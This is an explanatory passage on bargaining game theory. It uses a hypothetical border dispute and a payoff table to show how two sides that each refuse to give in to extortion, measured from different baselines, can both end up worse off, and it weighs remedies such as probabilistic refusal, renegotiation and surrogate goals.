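Diffractor describes a driver in Chicken who always goes straight and tells the second driver that swerving is their best reply. If the second driver proposes tossing a coin for who swerves, and warns of a crash if the first stays unfair, the first calls this a threat and refuses to give in. It is one by the first test, since the second driver would crash only to influence the first. But two drivers who both reason like the first will crash, each convinced that the other was making threats.

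The same thing can happen in the border dispute. Suppose that North and South each claim 60 of the valley's 100 units, North because of an old treaty and South because its people have farmed the land for generations. Each commits to imposing sanctions if the other refuses its claim. The country imposing sanctions would lose 10, and the other country would lose 40. Each sees its own sanctions as a fair penalty for taking what isn't the other's, and the other's sanctions as extortion. Both have resolved never to give in to extortion.

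North's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | South gives way | South refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **North gives way** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **North refuses** | 60, 40 | −50, −50 |

This is the 60/40 demand game with *d* = −50. Each country's claim to 60 units is also its refusal to be extorted. Both are resolved to refuse, so they leave the valley undivided and impose their sanctions. Together they lose 100 units of land and another 100 through the sanctions. In Nash's model, the two threats of sanctions would have cancelled out, and the countries would have split the valley evenly without imposing any.

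A country that weighed the risks would hold out for 60 only if it put the chance of the other's refusal below 20/110, or about 18 percent. A country that follows a rule against giving in to extortion doesn't make this calculation. North and South both sincerely follow such a rule, but they apply it from different baselines.

The rule also loses its power to deter. Kidnappers who hear that a government never pays ransom know that the policy applies to them. But North doesn't think of itself as an extortionist, so hearing that South never gives in to extortion gives it no reason to withdraw its claim. If South then refuses the claim, North thinks South is breaking a treaty and imposes sanctions, which South takes as proof that North was an extortionist all along.

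Some remedies work without settling who is right. If North demands 60 and South thinks North is owed only 40, the rule of refusing with a set probability has South accept just under (40 + 50)/(60 + 50) of the time, or about 82 percent. The calculation is the same whether South calls the demand unfair or extortionate. A renegotiation program could cancel both sets of sanctions and raise each country from −50 to 0, though the valley would remain undivided.

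A surrogate goal is less likely to work here than it was for Bob. If North only wants leverage, as Alice did, it might also accept a harmless substitute for its sanctions. But if North believes that South did wrong and deserves to suffer, a penalty that doesn't hurt South won't satisfy it.
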